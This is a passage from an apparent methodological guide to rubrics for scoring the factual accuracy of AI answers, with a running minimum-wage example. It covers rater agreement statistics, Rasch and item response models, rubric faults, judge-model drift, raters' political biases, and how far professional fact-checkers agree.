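| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Percent agreement is now 80%. Chance agreement is still 0.38, so $\kappa = 0.42/0.62 = 0.68$. The rubric still has three levels, and the next table compares this result with the result of merging levels.

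| How the ratings are analysed | Kappa before the new rule | Kappa after it |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Three levels, quadratic weighted | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| "Partly" merged into "inaccurate" | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| "Partly" merged into "accurate" | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Merging "partly accurate" into "accurate" gives a kappa above 0.68 without any revision, but only because raters no longer have to make the distinction they disagreed on most. The new rule then has no effect on kappa, so a team that merged these levels at the start would never notice that its original rule was ambiguous. If the team keeps the levels separate, it can see that its raters now agree much more on whether an answer is *fully* accurate, with kappa rising from 0.52 to 0.76.

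The example assumes a favorable case, in which the new rule settles 12 disputes and creates none. Even so, an improvement of this size would be hard to confirm. If kappa were 0.48 on one sample of 100 answers and 0.68 on a fresh sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about zero to 0.39. With 200 answers in each round, it would run from about 0.06 to 0.33.

### Strict raters and hard criteria

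An answer can fail a criterion because the answer is poor, because the criterion is demanding or because the rater is strict. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates the three separately. In its simplest form for pass-or-fail criteria,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i - b_j - s_r,$$

where $p$ is the probability that rater $r$ passes answer $i$ on criterion $j$. The quality of the answer is $\theta_i$, the difficulty of the criterion is $b_j$, and the severity of the rater is $s_r$.

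If an answer has a quality of 1 and a criterion has a difficulty of 0, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 would pass the answer 82% of the time, and a strict rater with a severity of 0.5 would pass it 62% of the time. If the lenient rater scored one AI model's answers and the strict rater scored another's, two equally good models would appear 20 points apart. The Rasch model can correct for this difference in severity, but only if the raters also score some of the same answers or are linked through other raters.

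Shin and colleagues' two experts had almost identical severities, −0.036 and +0.036. A reply with an otherwise even chance of passing would have a 50.9% chance with the first expert and a 49.1% chance with the second. But raters can be equally severe and still disagree. In the 100-answer example, both raters give the same average score, so a Rasch analysis wouldn't flag either of them, even though kappa is only 0.48. A single severity figure can also hide differences between criteria that cancel out. One of Shin and colleagues' experts passed fewer replies than the other for locating the student's mistake (48% against 54%) but more for the correctness of the suggested next step (87% against 83%).

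The difficulty estimates are harder to accept because they conflict with the raw pass rates. They make identifying and locating the student's mistake the hardest criteria, with estimated pass rates of about 18% for a typical reply, compared with 50% for providing guidance. Yet the experts passed about half of the replies on the first two criteria and only 40% on guidance. Both experts judged every reply on every criterion, so the model should put the criteria in roughly the same order as the raw pass rates. The analysis also adjusted for whether the student had supplied enough information, but only about 5% of students hadn't, far too few to reverse the order. Someone should check these estimates before using them to revise a rubric. Comparing estimates with raw pass rates takes a minute and is worth doing after any Rasch analysis.

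### Faults in the rubric itself

When the raters aren't to blame, the designer needs to find what is wrong with the rubric. Aich and colleagues' RIFT is a list of nine rubric faults, with rules for when each applies. The examples below apply the list to a rubric for the question about Port Ansel's minimum wage.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The answer is sufficiently accurate" |
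| Ungrounded verification | "All facts are true", with no source or date to check against |
| Bundled requirements | One point for the right year, rate and number of workers together |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about what happened after the rise |
| Rigidity | The rate must appear as "$16.00 per hour" |
| Redundancy | "States the rate correctly" and "Makes no error about the rate" |
| Hackability | "Contains at least ten figures" |
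| Misalignment | "Recommends whether other cities should follow" |
| Miscalibrated weights | Five points for the year and one for the effect on jobs |

Aich and colleagues class the first three as problems of reliability and the other six as problems of validity. Double rating is good at exposing the first three but could easily miss the others, because two raters will agree almost perfectly on whether an answer contains ten figures, even if that is a poor measure of accuracy.

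To test whether a rubric's faults could be diagnosed automatically, researchers deliberately damaged 60 rubrics written by experts. They measured 17 properties of each rubric, such as how many of its criteria a panel considered essential. A simple classifier using these measurements named the fault correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 working directly from the rubric's text.

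The comparison favours the classifier, which worked from the differences between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original. Claude saw one rubric at a time and could also answer that nothing was wrong. Claude's result is the more realistic guide for a designer with a new draft, who has no undamaged original to compare it with. Claude recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. It also missed the fault in all 60 rubrics that required verification but gave no method for it, which is probably the worst fault to miss in an accuracy rubric.

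Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. A panel of five personas played by GPT-5.5 decided what was essential, so this is a disagreement between human experts and simulated ones, and either could be right. The paper's other finding about weights, which depends less on fine rankings, is that on average an answer could fail one criterion the panel considered essential, meet all the others and still keep up to 95% of its score.

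### Drafts written by a language model

Many teams would like a model to write the first draft of a rubric. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had the small model Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations and compared them with rubrics written by physicians. About 56% of the criteria on each side had no close match on the other. When the model was first given the physicians' rubrics for similar questions, both figures fell to about 41%, though its criteria became more repetitive.

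These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. With a looser threshold, the share of unmatched model criteria fell from 56% to 9%. The measure also seems to be based on shared wording, because half of the best matches scored below the threshold of 0.2. That fits their average of about 0.19 for word overlap, but not their average of 0.52 when a judge model compared their meanings. Some of the "missing" criteria may therefore have been present but worded differently.

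It is better to compare the scores that the two kinds of rubric produce. Dhole and Agichtein had a judge model grade the same responses with physicians' rubrics and with model-written ones. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 when the model-written rubrics were generated without examples, and up to 0.55 when they were generated with similar rubrics as examples. That is too low for model-written rubrics to replace the physicians'.

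The average scores point to a more basic problem. The responses averaged 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics and −0.04 under the rubrics written without examples. One of those rubrics, about a woman in labour at a rural clinic, shows how this could happen. Five of its ten criteria give negative points for good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency of the situation. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so a response that met all ten criteria would score zero. It is worth scoring one obviously good answer with any draft rubric before the first trial round, because doing so would reveal this kind of mistake.

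### Which criteria to keep

A draft can also have too many criteria. The first rubric in Asthana, Saksena and Sahu's *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) had seven general criteria, plus extra ones for each type of task. An expert with over 15 years in consulting reduced it to five criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, to remove overlap and make grading less tiring. Requirements specific to one task became yes-or-no checks, about 15 per task.

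The study doesn't measure how this change affected agreement, though it sounds like an improvement. One expert graded each report, and a second reviewed the grades and could confirm, edit or reject them. Seeing the first grade is likely to influence the reviewer, so even a high confirmation rate would not show that two people grading independently would agree. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a study with double grading.

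The five criteria still overlap, with an average correlation of 0.60. The highest correlation, 0.74, is between "data integrity" (whether facts and figures are right) and "execution precision" (whether calculations and other operations are right). A wrong calculation produces a wrong figure, so one mistake may well lower both scores. But correlation alone doesn't prove that criteria are redundant, because good reports tend to do well on everything. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of search results, accounts for this by estimating each document's overall quality, removing its effect from the scores, and correlating what remains. On one dataset, its criteria also had an average correlation of 0.60, but the average fell to 0.12 after this adjustment. Asthana and colleagues could run the same check on their existing grades.

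That check uses item response theory, a family of models that includes Rasch's. As *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) explains, each criterion can have a discrimination $a_j$ as well as a difficulty $b_j$. The probability of passing is then

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}.$$

A high $a_j$ means that the criterion separates slightly better answers from slightly worse ones sharply. If every $a_j$ is 1, the result is the Rasch model without rater severity. The information that a criterion provides about quality is

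$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\, P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P_j(\theta)\bigr),$$

which is greatest when an answer has an even chance of passing.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use this to shorten rubrics. They first discard criteria on which judge models often disagree, then pick the most informative of the rest. The first filter estimates how consistently judges can apply a criterion from the number of outputs on which all of them agree:

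$$\hat q = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}.$$

At the strictest setting, a criterion needs a $\hat q$ of at least 0.80. If three judges agree on 13 of 15 outputs, the criterion scores $14/17 = 0.82$ and is kept, but if they agree on only 12, it scores 0.76 and is dropped. This is less strict than an earlier method that required the judges to agree on every output. With three judges and ten outputs, that method kept only about a quarter of the criteria. Even if every criterion were sound, we would expect that result if each judge made random mistakes 4.5% of the time.

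On a set of legal tasks, the filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. This gain came from removing criteria, not from the judges getting better at applying difficult ones. On two sets of financial tasks, the strictest setting removed more than half of the criteria. Removing badly worded criteria improves the rubric, but the designer should rewrite those that cover something important and hard to judge, such as whether a true statement misleads. The filter also didn't remove the judges' bias toward yes. On the legal tasks, they said yes 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the human labelers. The filter only helps when there are at least three judges, and it can't add missing criteria.

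On one set of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen by information reproduced the ranking of 15 AI systems to the target correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. However, the simpler model, which assumes that all criteria discriminate equally well, fitted best in five of the six datasets. The benefit therefore comes mainly from choosing criteria of medium difficulty, and there is little evidence that the method can identify the criteria that discriminate best.

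That makes the method risky for factual accuracy. If two criteria have equal discrimination, one that 99% of answers pass provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as one that half pass, so the method would tend to drop the first. If the dropped criterion is "gives a safe dose", the shorter rubric would rank the systems just as well but miss the one answer in a hundred that gives a potentially fatal dose.

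### When raters' standards change

People need criteria to grade answers, but grading changes their criteria. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in 2024. According to *RubricCraft* (2026), they also found that some criteria make sense only in relation to the outputs people have seen. For example, a designer might not think of a rule for true but misleading statements until an answer like Port Ansel's came up.

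*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, criticizes software that makes users state all their criteria at the start. It argues that reading outputs one at a time isn't enough either, because a scoring rule has to capture what answers with the same score have in common and how they differ from answers with other scores. After a trial round, a rubric designer can compare answers this way by hand, such as by laying those that scored 3 beside those that scored 4.

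Criteria drift is useful early in a trial because it is how the rubric improves, but it is a problem during the real rating because raters no longer judge early and late answers by the same standard. If all of one model's answers come first, a change in the raters' standard could look like a difference between models. Mixing the order of the answers prevents this, though the drift still adds noise.

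Including a few old answers in each new round shows whether raters' scoring has drifted. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, rating one control idea both times. One of the paper's two corrections subtracts each person's change on the control idea from their later ratings. Suppose raters of factual accuracy gave ten old answers an average of 3.4 in the first round and 3.1 in the second, while the average for each round's new answers fell from 3.5 to 3.0. About 0.3 of that 0.5 drop would be due to the raters. The raters must never have discussed the old answers, and ten are better than one because ratings of a single answer are noisy.

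Practice doesn't guarantee improvement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They often confused one criterion with another, and in one case gave high marks for apparent effort and length rather than factual accuracy. If all the raters pick up the same bad habit, agreement will rise even if their scores are wrong. The designer can detect this by including some answers with planted errors, for which the correct scores are known.

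Judge models can drift too. *Who Drifted* (2026) reproduces this either by changing the judge's version or by making its scoring prompt stricter. The stricter prompt includes the instruction "when torn between two adjacent scores always choose the lower". If someone added that line between tests of two models, the model tested second would be at a disadvantage. The freeze should therefore cover the judge's exact version and prompt as well as the rubric.

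A judge may also fail to apply a change to the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench and kept the conversations and responses the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not most. After changing a rule, the designer should test the judge on a few answers whose verdicts ought to change.

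### Rescoring finished ratings

Sometimes the designer finds a bad rule after the real rating has finished. If raters gave reasons, the designer may be able to rescore their ratings without starting again. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, with answers to questions about news articles. Crowd workers said whether each answer was complete or was missing minor, major or all relevant information, and explained why. GPT-4 then converted each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, using a rubric the researchers wrote after reading the explanations.

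Three experts did the same conversion for 145 ratings. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points, compared with 12.9 when it had no rubric. A fixed conversion of the four labels to 100, 70, 30 and 0 differed by 10.1. Most of GPT-4's improvement over the fixed conversion came from spacing the labels better, since replacing each score with GPT-4's average for that label gave a difference of 8.4, almost as good as reading each explanation separately. For answers missing major information, the fixed conversion was closer to the experts than GPT-4 was, at 12.8 points against 14.4.

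Agreement between the workers hardly changed, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.33 before rescoring and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues wanted to preserve real differences of opinion, so for them this is a good result. But rescoring can't replace a trial round when the aim is to make raters agree. Rescoring works best when raters noticed the same fault but the old rubric didn't say how much it should count. If 12 raters wrote that an answer left out the region's employment growth, the designer can apply a new rule about misleading statements to all 12 ratings. If a rater missed the omission, their comments wouldn't mention it, and someone would have to check that answer again.

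## Scoring accuracy in value-laden content

Raters A and B reached the same score on the rewritten Port Ansel scale partly because it leaves out the disputed claim that the wage rise caused restaurants to close (e) and the judgement that it was unfair to small businesses (f). Leaving these out makes rating easier, but a model could then fill half an answer with one-sided opinion and still get a 5. A rubric for political or moral subjects needs a way to handle such statements, and the options depend on why raters disagree about them.

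### Four sources of disagreement

Some statements are value judgements presented as fact. Two raters can know everything about Port Ansel's economy and still disagree about whether the city "should never have raised its minimum wage", because one cares more about workers' pay and the other about owners' costs. No rubric can settle that disagreement, but raters can leave the statement out of the accuracy score and record whether the response presented it as somebody's opinion.

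Words like "cruel" and "unfair" both describe and evaluate. People who agree that a prison keeps inmates alone for 23 hours a day may disagree about whether this is cruel. If a response gives the description separately, raters can check it. Statement (f) uses "unfair" without such a description, so the word could mean that small firms had no extra time to comply, that the rise cost them a larger share of their revenue, or only that the writer disapproves. Raters who guess at the meaning will check different things, so the rubric should limit them to what the response states explicitly.

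Experts also disagree on some factual questions, such as (e). Politics may affect which studies people trust, but the question is about what happened, and better evidence might answer it. In the meantime, raters can check whether the response reports the disagreement. They need to know which disagreements count, for example those between published studies but not those between politicians, because otherwise they can find a dispute about almost anything.

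Some raters resist settled facts, such as human-caused climate change, for political reasons. For these facts, the rubric should give the correct answer and its source, and the team should count a rater's rejection of that answer as an error.

A 2015 study by Marietta and colleagues, summarised in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), found that agreement among three American fact-checking outlets varied by topic. The outlets agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only one had assessed claims about the influence of racism. Three topics are too few to prove much, but the results are consistent with settled facts being easier to agree on than contested causes.

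### A two-step rubric

In the first step, the rater puts each statement into one of three classes:

- **Checkable:** the evidence settles whether the statement is true.
- **Disputed:** evidence could settle it, but the kinds of source named in the rubric disagree.
- **Evaluative:** people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the statement.

In the second step, the rater scores accuracy on the checkable statements only, using the rewritten scale. A separate criterion, fair reporting, covers the disputed and evaluative statements. Each of these gets 0 if the response states it without marking it as disputed or as opinion, 1 if the response marks it but gives only one side, and 2 if the response marks it and gives the main opposing position.

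| Statement | Class | Accuracy | Fair reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The year, (b) the rate | Checkable | Correct | Not scored |
| (c) 40,000 workers | Checkable | False | Not scored |
| (d) Restaurant employment grew | Checkable | Misleading | Not scored |
| (e) The rise caused closures | Disputed | Not scored | 0 |
| (f) The rise was unfair | Evaluative | Not scored | 0 |

The answer still gets 3 out of 5 for accuracy, because one claim is false, but it now also gets 0 out of 4 for fair reporting. Suppose the model replaced its last sentence with this:

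> Some studies link the rise to restaurant closures, while others find no effect. The chamber of commerce called it unfair to small businesses, and the restaurant workers' union called it overdue.

The fair reporting score would rise to 4 out of 4. As long as the new sentences were true, the accuracy score would stay at 3, because the number of workers would still be wrong.

Raters need to check opinions that a response attributes to someone, because whether the chamber of commerce called the rise unfair is an ordinary factual question. The accuracy score can therefore cover these attributions, but a model could exploit this by accurately quoting five opponents and one half-hearted supporter. The designer may therefore have to list the main positions in advance, much as GAMUT lists the facts that a complete answer should contain.

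Raters shouldn't assess settled facts for fair reporting. They should score "Scientists are divided over whether human activity is warming the climate" as a false statement about scientists, even though it sounds balanced. Otherwise a model could improve its fairness score by presenting settled facts as disputed.

### Where the classification is itself contested

The two-step rubric shifts some of the disagreement between raters from scoring to classification. A careful rater who opposes minimum wages might call (e) checkable and true, citing the studies he thinks are best, while a careful rater who supports them might call it checkable and false. A rater who takes "unfair" to mean that small firms paid a larger share of their revenue would also call (f) checkable.

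Even (d), which counts as misleading because it omits the region's faster growth, can become political. Suppose restaurant employment in the city had been falling by 3% a year before the rise. A supporter could then say that 2% growth was a turnaround and that the regional comparison is the misleading one. Requiring raters to write down a false conclusion and a correcting fact doesn't help, because each side can supply both. The designer could name the relevant comparison before anyone sees the answers, but choosing it takes some judgement about what matters.

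Published agreement figures can hide disputes over which statements are checkable. Suppose two raters classify 100 statements. They agree that 60 are checkable and 20 are not, but split on the other 20, with each rater calling ten of those checkable. They then give the same accuracy verdict on 57 of the 60. The team could truthfully report 95% agreement on accuracy, but the raters reached the same result on only 77 of the 100 statements, and kappa for the classification is 0.52. The 20 statements they split on are probably the most political ones, so the 95% describes an easier set.

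A rubric's designer could classify every statement before rating starts. This would prevent raters from disagreeing about classifications, but the designer's politics could influence every one. A panel with mixed politics is safer, though it shouldn't simply vote, because partisans who resist a settled fact would get it classified as "disputed". Panel members should have to cite the evidence they think divides the experts.

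### Raters' own politics

La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020), in *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, had crowd workers judge the truthfulness of political statements that experts had already rated. Workers tended to trust content that matched their own beliefs, even when the experts had rated it false.

In their experiment on rating scales, Roitero and colleagues also measured how well each worker separated true statements from false ones ("discernment"). Liberals did better than conservatives by 0.45 on a standardised score, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.03 to 0.88). Opponents of a wall on the US southern border also did better than its supporters. Differences by party identification and by views on environmental regulation were not significant, but only 11% of workers opposed stronger regulation, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference on that question.

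These results show that some groups agreed with the fact-checkers more than others did, but not that people favour their own side. The fact-checkers' verdicts are also assumed to be correct. Someone who thinks fact-checkers lean left would expect liberals to agree with them more often.

In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), Draws, La Barbera and colleagues tested whether crowd workers favour their own party. Their exploratory analysis of data from Soprano and colleagues' study of truthfulness dimensions showed a slight tendency for workers, especially Republicans, to overrate statements from their own party. They then preregistered their hypotheses and collected 2,200 new ratings on the same set of statements, but found no significant evidence that errors depended on whether the worker's party matched the statement's (p = 0.11).

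That doesn't rule out partisan bias. A third of the statements came from Australian politicians, whose parties don't correspond exactly to the American workers' parties. Party also only roughly predicts whether someone supports a particular claim, since people often disagree with their own party on some issue.

Draws and colleagues found that workers overrated speakers they liked and underrated speakers they disliked. The correlation between liking and error was 0.25, so liking accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors. Some of this correlation could arise because a believable statement makes people like the speaker more. Confident workers also made larger errors. So did workers with a stronger belief in science, contrary to the hypothesis, but that result appeared only after adjusting for other traits and may not be reliable.

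The speaker in an AI answer usually isn't a politician, and a team can hide which model wrote the answer, as the EBU did. But raters can still see the answer's politics and the names of any politicians it quotes.

Another precaution is to balance the panel politically. Suppose Democrats rate a favourable statement about the minimum wage half a level too high, and Republicans rate it half a level too low. The average rating from five Democrats and five Republicans would be correct, but the average from eight Democrats and two Republicans would be 0.3 levels too high. Crowds are often unbalanced unless researchers correct for it. In Draws and colleagues' experiment, 53% of workers considered themselves Democrats and 27% Republicans. Balancing works only if the two sides' biases are opposite and about equally large, and it won't remove a misconception that both sides share.

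*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, warns that cognitive biases may be embedded in the data used to train automated fact-checking systems. A judge model trained on biased ratings could likewise learn the bias and apply it very consistently.

### How often professional fact-checkers agree

Professionals do better than crowd workers, but they still disagree quite often. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers each researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, and labelled them true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. On average, a pair of fact-checkers therefore agreed on about 63% of articles. Fleiss' kappa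 was 0.38, which implies that they would have agreed on about 41% by chance alone.

The fact-checkers also rated each article on seven scales related to accuracy. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for other articles. The gap fits the idea that politics makes accuracy harder to judge, but with only about 100 articles of each kind, part of it could be chance.

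Allen and colleagues compared three professional fact-checkers with politically balanced groups of laypeople who read only the headline and opening sentences. When laypeople could also see the publisher, the average rating of 22 of them had a correlation of 0.66 with the average fact-checker rating. Individual fact-checkers had a correlation of only 0.62 with one another, but the comparison favours the crowd because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. The crowd's 0.66 is lower than that, but still impressive for people who did no research.

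Fact-checking organisations are hard to compare because they rarely check the same statements. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker overlapped on only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "half true" to "mostly false" range. This may be partly because politicians use ambiguous wording.

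The 2017 draft of Lim's paper reported a kappa of 0.52, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). It also reported that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* had given "completely opposite" ratings to 14 of 70 statements. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, explained that this came from merging five rating levels into two. Neither outlet had given its top rating to a statement that the other put in its bottom two levels. But four claims that PolitiFact called "mostly false" got two Pinocchios from the *Post*, and the merge put these neighbouring ratings in opposite categories.

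*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's statements during his first term. For 109 statements that both had rated, their ratings of how deceptive each statement was had a correlation of only 0.45. Most differences were one level. One of the larger ones concerned Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave it four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers", while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

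The *Post*'s database covered only statements with two to four Pinocchios, and this narrow range probably lowers the correlation. The limited coverage also weakens another of the study's conclusions, that the outlets almost always agreed on whether a statement was true or false. Only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true was in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading statements, but some of the other 63 may be missing because the *Post* never checked them.

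Lee and colleagues used a much larger sample. They matched fact-checks by Snopes and PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022 and found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228 cases to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks, such as "scam" and "satire" | 98 |
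| The outlets focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Remaining cases, mainly because of timing | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement was high, with one contradiction in 749 claims. For someone designing a rubric, the 59 differences in focus also matter. In one example, Snopes and PolitiFact both knew that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated the claim "false", but PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. A clear rule should prevent raters with the same facts from giving different scores. If these 59 count as disagreements and the differences in labels, claims and timing are set aside, the outlets agreed about 90% of the time. Part of that agreement is chance, since both mostly check claims that turn out to be false.

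### The dispute over whether fact-checking is consistent

Critics doubt that anyone can defend fact-checking by citing agreement figures. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one fact, and label predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They argued that in doing so, fact-checkers assume facts are never open to interpretation, and therefore see genuine political disagreements as lies.

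Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralised, partly by including organisations that don't check facts regularly. She also presented a study of advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential campaigns, in which fact-checkers were highly consistent. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives what appear to be the study's figures. On 150 claims checked by at least two of the three main outlets, agreement was between 95% and 100% for every combination of outlets.

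Those figures are much higher than Lim's, probably because, as Poynter reports, Amazeen counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same, so "mostly true" and "pants on fire" would match. She told Poynter that she did this because the outlets' scales didn't correspond level by level, which is a fair reason. But if the outlets called nearly all the claims inaccurate to some degree, most of the agreement could be due to chance, and the figures don't include the number of claims each outlet called accurate.

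In the rejoinder *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) argued that shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. He also accused Amazeen of ignoring the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes.

He is right that agreement alone can't rule out a shared bias, though this doesn't show that there is one. The point about causes is more useful for rubrics because it applies to (e). A fact-checker with only a true-to-false scale has to place a disputed causal claim somewhere on it, while a rater using the two-step rubric can record the dispute. The criticism of scoring several facts as one is also a good argument for scoring claim by claim.

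The two sides differ more in their conclusions than in their evidence. Fact-checkers seem to agree well on whether a political claim is inaccurate at all, but much less well on how inaccurate it is. Raters using a rubric with several levels of political accuracy have to make the second judgement. *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017) takes a different approach, defending fact-checking against its critics with a detailed account of how professionals do it.

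### Strict guidelines or raters' own views

A team can ask raters to apply its rules or to give their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. It recommends choosing one deliberately, because a dataset that mixes them is hard to interpret.

In one experiment, three groups of annotators labeled posts that might be hate speech. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful. The second applied detailed guidelines and agreed with one another far more. The third applied only a short definition instead of giving their opinions, and agreed about as little as the first. Telling annotators to set their opinions aside therefore doesn't seem to be enough. They need rules to use in place of those opinions in specific cases.

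For (f), a descriptive question would be "Was the wage rise unfair to small businesses?" A prescriptive one would be "Does the response call a policy unfair in its own voice?" A shop owner and a union organiser would probably disagree on the first question but could easily agree on the second.

High agreement under strict guidelines shows that annotators understood the guidelines, but not that the guidelines define hate speech correctly. Someone who rejects that definition has no reason to accept the labels. Accuracy rubrics have the same problem wherever they contain a contestable choice, such as the right comparison for (d). The problem is smaller for checkable statements, where the team can defend a rule with evidence.

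### When more than one score is defensible

Sometimes a rater can see good reasons for two different scores. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater is sure of a score but the scores differ. If each rater has to choose one score, indeterminacy and disagreement look the same in the results.

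Suppose two raters have identical opinions about 100 answers. They think only one score is right for 60 of the answers, and either of two scores would be fine for the other 40. If each picks at random between the two, they will agree on all 60 and about half of the 40, or about 80%. Better training can't raise that figure, because the raters already agree about everything. A rule for breaking ties could raise it to 100% without making anyone's judgement more accurate.

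Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every score they consider acceptable, instead of forcing them to choose one. This matters when a team uses human ratings to choose between judge models. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have one acceptable score and 40 have two, and raters forced to choose between the two pick the lower one 90% of the time. Judge X scores all 60 clear answers correctly and always gives the higher acceptable score on the other 40. Judge Y gets six of the clear answers wrong and always gives the lower acceptable score on the other 40. Judge Y would match the forced choices more often, even though only Judge X gives an acceptable score every time.

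| How the team assesses the judges | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the one score that raters had to choose | 64% | 90% |
| Gives a score that raters marked as acceptable | 100% | 94% |

Judge Y gives six wrong scores and Judge X gives none, yet Judge Y looks far better under forced choice because it breaks ties the way people do.

If raters can mark several scores for an answer, a rater who marks three of five levels every time will accept 60% of random scores, so a team should also report how many levels raters marked on average. Raters may also use the option to avoid hard decisions. They should use it only when more than one score is still defensible after they have checked the evidence.

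The option to accept more than one label suits (e) and (f) better than (c). A rater might reasonably accept either "disputed" or "checkable" for a causal claim on which most but not all studies agree, but no rater should accept both "correct" and "false" for the number of workers.

### Rubrics for even-handedness and moral reasoning

AI companies have also written rubrics that score how a model handles political topics, apart from whether its facts are right. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI describes five kinds of bias for a judge model to look for:

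- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's political language
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing political questions without good reason

Only some of these concern the content of disputed statements. The third would penalise (f) and the fourth would probably penalise (e). The others concern how the model treats the person asking, so a response with no false or one-sided statements could still do badly on them.

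Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides. For Port Ansel, one prompt could ask for an essay defending the wage rise and the other for an essay attacking it. A judge model compares the two responses for even-handedness and checks for refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views. Raters don't have to decide which side is right, only whether the responses treat the two sides differently, as when one essay is three confident paragraphs and the other is a list of caveats.

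But a pair of essays can be even-handed and still inaccurate. If both wrongly say that the rise covered 40,000 workers, the pair can still get full marks for even-handedness. If the evidence strongly favours one side on some factual point, one of two equally confident essays may have to be misleading. It therefore makes more sense to score even-handedness separately from accuracy, and to apply that score mainly to evaluative and disputed statements.

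MoReBench (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, comes closer to scoring value judgements themselves. Experts wrote criteria for what good reasoning about each moral dilemma should include or avoid, such as identifying the people affected and weighing the main considerations. A model can therefore score well with any defensible conclusion. The criteria also give raters something more concrete to check than whether the conclusion is right.

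Having experts write the criteria doesn't remove values from the rubric. For a dilemma about the minimum wage, an expert has to decide whether the response must consider small businesses' freedom to set wages, and how much that should count. Two raters could agree that a response left this out but disagree about whether it should have been included. To find out how much the criteria depend on who writes them, a team would need to have several experts with different moral views write criteria for the same dilemma, then score the same responses with each set.

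### Removing disagreement or keeping it

The case for removing disagreement is strongest for settled facts. A company that publishes an accuracy score needs a clear standard, and a false statement is still false if half the panel believes it. Much disagreement is also noise rather than a range of opinion worth preserving. Tang and colleagues' crowd workers, for example, changed their own ratings within a week.

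Averaging raters' scores can hide information that users need. A panel of ten would give an answer an average of 3 if everyone chose 3, or if five people chose 1 and five chose 5. The answer is probably mediocre in the first case and probably touches on a divisive subject in the second. A majority vote is no better, since it lets the larger political group on the panel decide. *Fact-checking in journalism* argues that fact-checking methods should openly acknowledge their subjective elements, partly because automated systems could otherwise reproduce their biases.

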